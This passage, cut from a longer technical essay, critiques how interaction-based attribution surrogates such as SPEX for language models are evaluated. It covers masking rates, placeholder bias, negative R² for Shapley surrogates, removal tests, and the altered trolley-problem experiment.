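| 0.5 | 200 ± 10 | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 280 ± 9 | 67% | 43% | 1.2% |
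| 0.9 | 360 ± 6 | 269% | 80% | 0.01% |

With p = 0.9, the AND contributes more variance than a single word, because masking any of its five words switches it off. It also looks mostly like five separate word effects, even though the function is the same in every row and its Möbius expansion is always one fifth-order term. A figure such as the first-order share of 44 percent for DROP therefore depends on both the model and the choice of masks, and lighter masking could give a very different figure.

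Light masking can also miss information that is repeated. If five sentences each state the answer, a mask that keeps each sentence with probability p = 0.9 hides all five only once in 100,000 draws, so the output hardly ever changes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) shows the effect on attribution by testing whether deletion scores can distinguish claims a model took from a source from claims it recalled from memory. It reports AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Across six models, deleting one source at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67, and deleting the whole context scored between 0.62 and 0.75. The sparse surrogate from *ContextCite*, fitted to 64 random deletions per claim, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's explanation is that the model can often produce the same claim from the remaining sources or from memory, so deletion lowers the claim's score only a little,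 whichever source the model used.

*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) compares several values of p for CLIP, a model that matches images and captions. It fits second-order surrogates, uses them to choose which image patches and words to delete, and averages the results over 1,000 image–caption pairs. Surrogates fitted with p = 0.7 worked better when less than half of the input was missing, and those fitted with p = 0.3 worked better when more was missing. The best explanation therefore depends on the amount of masking, at least for CLIP, which does not generate text and takes short inputs.

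Neither Kang and colleagues nor Butler and colleagues report R² for long prompts at any p other than 0.5. Testing an existing surrogate on 1,000 masks with p = 0.9 would add about 3 percent to the number of queries SPEX uses for a 400-word prompt.

It is unclear whether the LIME results of Kang and colleagues show that single-word effects are much the same in lightly and heavily masked text. LIME is a first-order method that gives more weight to masks close to the original text, yet in 16 of 17 length groups its R² on uniform masks is within 0.02 of the unweighted regression's. The effects could be similar, or the weights could have hardly differed. The weights would hardly differ if the training masks were themselves uniform, because nearly all of them would hide about half of a long text. Kang and colleagues do not specify LIME's sampling or how fast its weights fall with distance from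 the original text.

### Why Shapley surrogates have a negative R²

The same mismatch explains the poor scores of surrogates built from Shapley values, whose average R² falls from 0.62 on the shortest film reviews to −17.31 on the longest. Such a surrogate normally starts from the model's output for the fully masked text and adds the Shapley value of each unmasked word. It therefore matches the model exactly on the fully masked text and the complete text, but not necessarily on partly masked text.

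In the invented example with "never" and "fails", the Shapley values are 1 and 0 and the output without either word is 2. The surrogate predicts 3 for "never" alone and 2 for "fails" alone, but the true values are −1 and −2. Its R² is −0.88, although it makes no error on the complete sentence.

The method for estimating Shapley values also gives more weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the words. KernelSHAP, which Kang and colleagues used, fits a regression in which the total weight of all masks that keep j of n words is proportional to 1/(j(n − j)). For 400 words, the masks that keep one word have 100 times the total weight of those that keep 200. Masks that keep between 170 and 230 words, which make up nearly all uniform masks, get less than 5 percent of the total weight.

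A simple case shows why the scores get worse with length. Suppose the output depends only on the share of words kept and rises from 0 for none to 1 for all. Around the halfway point it rises at the same rate as a straight line would, but is 0.1 higher. All words have the same Shapley value, so the surrogate is the straight line, and on uniform masks it is always about 0.1 too low. The standard deviation of the output is 1/(2√n), which shrinks as n grows, so the same error weighs more:

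R² ≈ 1 − 0.1² · 4n.

This gives an R² of 0.52 for 12 words, −15 for 400 and −59 for 1,500. Adding 0.1 to every prediction would raise all three to about 1. Refitting only the constant term of the real Shapley surrogates would show how much of their negative R² comes from such an offset, but Kang and colleagues do not report this.

Shapley values can therefore still be useful for the full text when R² is negative. As Thies and colleagues define them, the Shapley value of a word in a 400-word prompt gives a weight of 1/400 to the change that the word makes when all others are present, while the Banzhaf value gives it a weight of 2^(−399). In the example with the AND of ten words, deleting one of them lowers the output by 10. Its Shapley value is 1 and its Banzhaf value is 0.02. Both are far below 10, but the Shapley value is large enough to show that the word matters.

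### Two hundred placeholders

Besides removing information, masking can produce text of a kind that language models seldom see in training. Kang and colleagues replace each hidden word with a marker for unknown words, so a masked 400-word paragraph contains about 200 copies of the marker. Qin and colleagues argue that a placeholder removes a word's meaning without creating an input unlike the training data, and illustrate this with one hidden word in "He is a green hand". Their argument is plausible for one word in a short sentence, but much less so when half of a long paragraph is hidden.

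Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, study the resulting distortion, known as missingness bias. In one of their examples, a classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant parts of the image but leave the tumour visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often a model chooses each class on masked and on complete inputs. Their tests include running Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions after replacing 0 to 90 percent of the words with a placeholder string. Across their experiments, the severity of the bias correlated strongly with the share of the input they masked.

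With uniform masks, R² can be high despite this bias. Suppose each placeholder moves a logit 0.01 points towards one class, so 400 placeholders move it 4 points. At 200 placeholders, the output is 2 points off. But the number of placeholders varies by only about 10 between masks, so the bias varies by about 0.1. A surrogate absorbs the 2 points into its constant and gives every word the same tiny effect. Its R² stays high, even though it describes outputs that the placeholders have shifted towards another answer.

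Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias with a linear correction to the model's logits, trained to make predictions on masked inputs match those on the complete inputs. In the simplest version, the correction multiplies each logit by one number and adds another. If this version were applied to the single logit that SPEX explains for film reviews, it would multiply all non-constant Fourier coefficients by the same number, leaving R² and the number of important terms unchanged. They found that separate corrections for different masking rates work better, and those could change the coefficients' relative sizes.

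Another option is to block attention to the hidden tokens, so that other positions get no information from them. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses this method for a model that processes images and text, on the grounds that substitutes such as black pixels still carry information. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses it for language models and never hides more than 20 percent of the context. Blocking attention avoids the 200 placeholders, but it leaves gaps that don't occur in ordinary text either. The SPEX experiments use only one kind of mask for text, so they cannot show how much their results depend on the placeholder.

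### Scoring an answer the model no longer gives

In the question-answering tasks, the question stays visible. When half of the paragraph is masked, the model may produce a different answer, or a guess based on its training data, but the value function still measures only the original answer.

On a logarithmic scale, much of the variance can then come from differences that have no effect on what the model writes. Suppose one group of masks leaves the answer's log-probability spread evenly between −12 and −20, or probabilities from six in a million down to two in a billion. Another group leaves it spread evenly between −2.3 and −0.1, or from 10 to 90 percent. The variance within the first group is 13 times that within the second, although the model would almost never give the answer under any mask in the first group. A surrogate could therefore have a good R² mainly because it predicts the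 differences among these tiny probabilities.

Kang and colleagues also average over the tokens of the answer, and the model scores each token with the earlier tokens of the original answer in its context. Given the first half of a name, the model may easily predict the second half even if the name is masked in the paragraph. Reporting R² separately for the masks on which the model still gives its original answer would show whether the surrogate predicts the cases that matter most. This would require enough such masks, which is another reason to test with a larger p.

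### Removing the most important units

A removal test takes a few units out of the complete text to check whether a method has found the most important sources. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) distinguishes this from a test of the method's predictions for arbitrary deletions. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

In the removal tests from the previous section, Kang and colleagues removed the 3 to 7 units that each surrogate had picked and divided the change in the output by the output's original size. A text missing 7 of its 100 words keeps 8.6 standard deviations more words than a uniform mask keeps on average, so a surrogate that does well on this test extrapolates well enough to choose influential units.

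For film reviews of 64 to 127 words, the scale of the plot on Kang and colleagues' poster runs from 1.2 to 2.2. A change of more than 1 is larger than the original output, so it can turn a positive logit negative. For DROP and HotpotQA, the scales run only from 0.003 to 0.014, so removing up to seven words or sentences changed the output by about 1 percent of its size. If the original answer had a log-probability of −0.5, a 1 percent change would lower its probability from 60.7 to 60.4 percent.

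Removing seven sentences from a HotpotQA prompt has surprisingly little effect, given that at most three sentences contain the information needed for the answer. The model may produce the answer from memory or from other parts of the prompt, or the plots may use a scale that the paper does not describe. SPEX still ranks units better than its competitors on these tasks, but the test gives little evidence that the units SPEX picks determine the answer.

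In their version of the test, Butler and colleagues report that the units ProxySPEX picks influence the output over 20 percent more than those that first-order methods pick. This is the best evidence that interactions found in half-masked text help identify what matters in a nearly complete long prompt. But the score uses absolute values, so a surrogate scores just as well when the output moves in the opposite direction from its prediction.

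Testing whether the less influential units are unimportant requires removing them. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* hides tokens in two orders, from most to least influential and from least to most. If an explanation is complete, hiding the least influential tokens first should leave the output almost unchanged. The removal tests in SPEX and ProxySPEX remove only the most influential units.

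Another check would be to delete each word on its own and compare the effects with the surrogate's predictions. This would expose a case like the AND of ten words, where the surrogate predicts 0.02 instead of 10, but it would still miss redundant words. A 400-word prompt needs only 401 queries, about 1 percent of SPEX's budget. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to approximate all the single-deletion effects when the model is sufficiently stable.

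### Sentences that human annotators marked

HotpotQA includes human labels for the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. Kang and colleagues compared SPEX with two methods that list all interactions up to order three. For each of the three methods, they took the ten strongest interactions, calculated the share of sentences in each interaction that were labeled, and averaged the ten shares.

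SPEX led by 8.8, 9.2 and 6.2 percentage points with 1,344, 5,376 and 21,504 masks. These budgets were for prompts of 12 to 36 sentences, so the comparison does not cover inputs with hundreds of units. The plot's vertical axis ends at 30 percent, so most sentences in the top interactions had no label. A perfect score is impossible for most questions because their two labelled sentences form only three different sets, but a method could still reach 77 percent by filling the other seven places with triples that contain both sentences.

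The explanations may be right even when they agree poorly with the labels, because the labels record which sentences a person needs, and the model may use other sentences or its memory. High agreement would be more informative, since the method uses only the model's outputs and not the labels.

The one long example is a prompt of 128 sentences. The question is on which weekday a magazine comes out, and the magazine is identified only by its nomination of the actor George Rainsford for an award in 2017. The reader has to combine an article about the actor with one about the magazine. Annotators marked three sentences, and SPEX returned exactly these three as its strongest third-order interaction. There are 341,376 possible triples, so this is very unlikely to be luck, and it shows that SPEX can find a meaningful interaction among more than a hundred sentences. But Kang and colleagues present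 only this one illustration and do not say how often SPEX succeeds on prompts of this length. The ranking also covers only triples, so single sentences and pairs outside the labelled set could have had larger effects.

### The altered trolley problem

Only the trolley experiment checks an interaction on fluent text without placeholders. In the usual puzzle, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people and a lever can divert it. Kang and colleagues changed the story so that the trolley is heading away from the people, and added that pulling the lever might strain the reader, who has not stretched. The model has to say whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The correct answer is "True", but GPT-4o mini (2024) answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

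Shapley values attributed the model's error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a strong negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle, in which these words appear together.

In their later plain-language account, Butler and colleagues report that replacing "trolley" with synonyms such as "tram" had little effect on the answers, but replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. This follow-up experiment measured actual answers to readable prompts, so neither the placeholder nor the log-probability scale can explain the result. It is good evidence that these words matter and that the Shapley values were misleading.

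This is weaker evidence for a four-way interaction. There are sixteen ways to choose which of the four words to replace, counting the original text, and the account describes only two replacements. If replacing only "pulling" and "lever" also fixed the error, the two occurrences of "trolley" would not be needed to explain it. Replacing four other words would be a useful control, because any rewording might make the text less like the famous puzzle. Running all sixteen prompts and a few such controls would settle both points.

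Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got the same puzzle right in 11.8 percent of 1,000 runs, and SPEX traced its errors to different words. Many words in the last sentence, which is about stretching, individually had negative effects, and "you haven't yet" formed a significant third-order interaction. The negative effects are surprising because the sentence gives a reason not to pull the lever, which should help. When Kang and colleagues deleted the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent. If they again used 1,000 runs, the gain of 9 points is more than five standard errors, so the sentence did lower the model's accuracy.

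Deleting all fifteen words at once does not separate the interaction among the words "you haven't yet" from the effects of the other words. Without the sentence, the model still failed in 79 percent of the runs, so about nine tenths of its errors remained.
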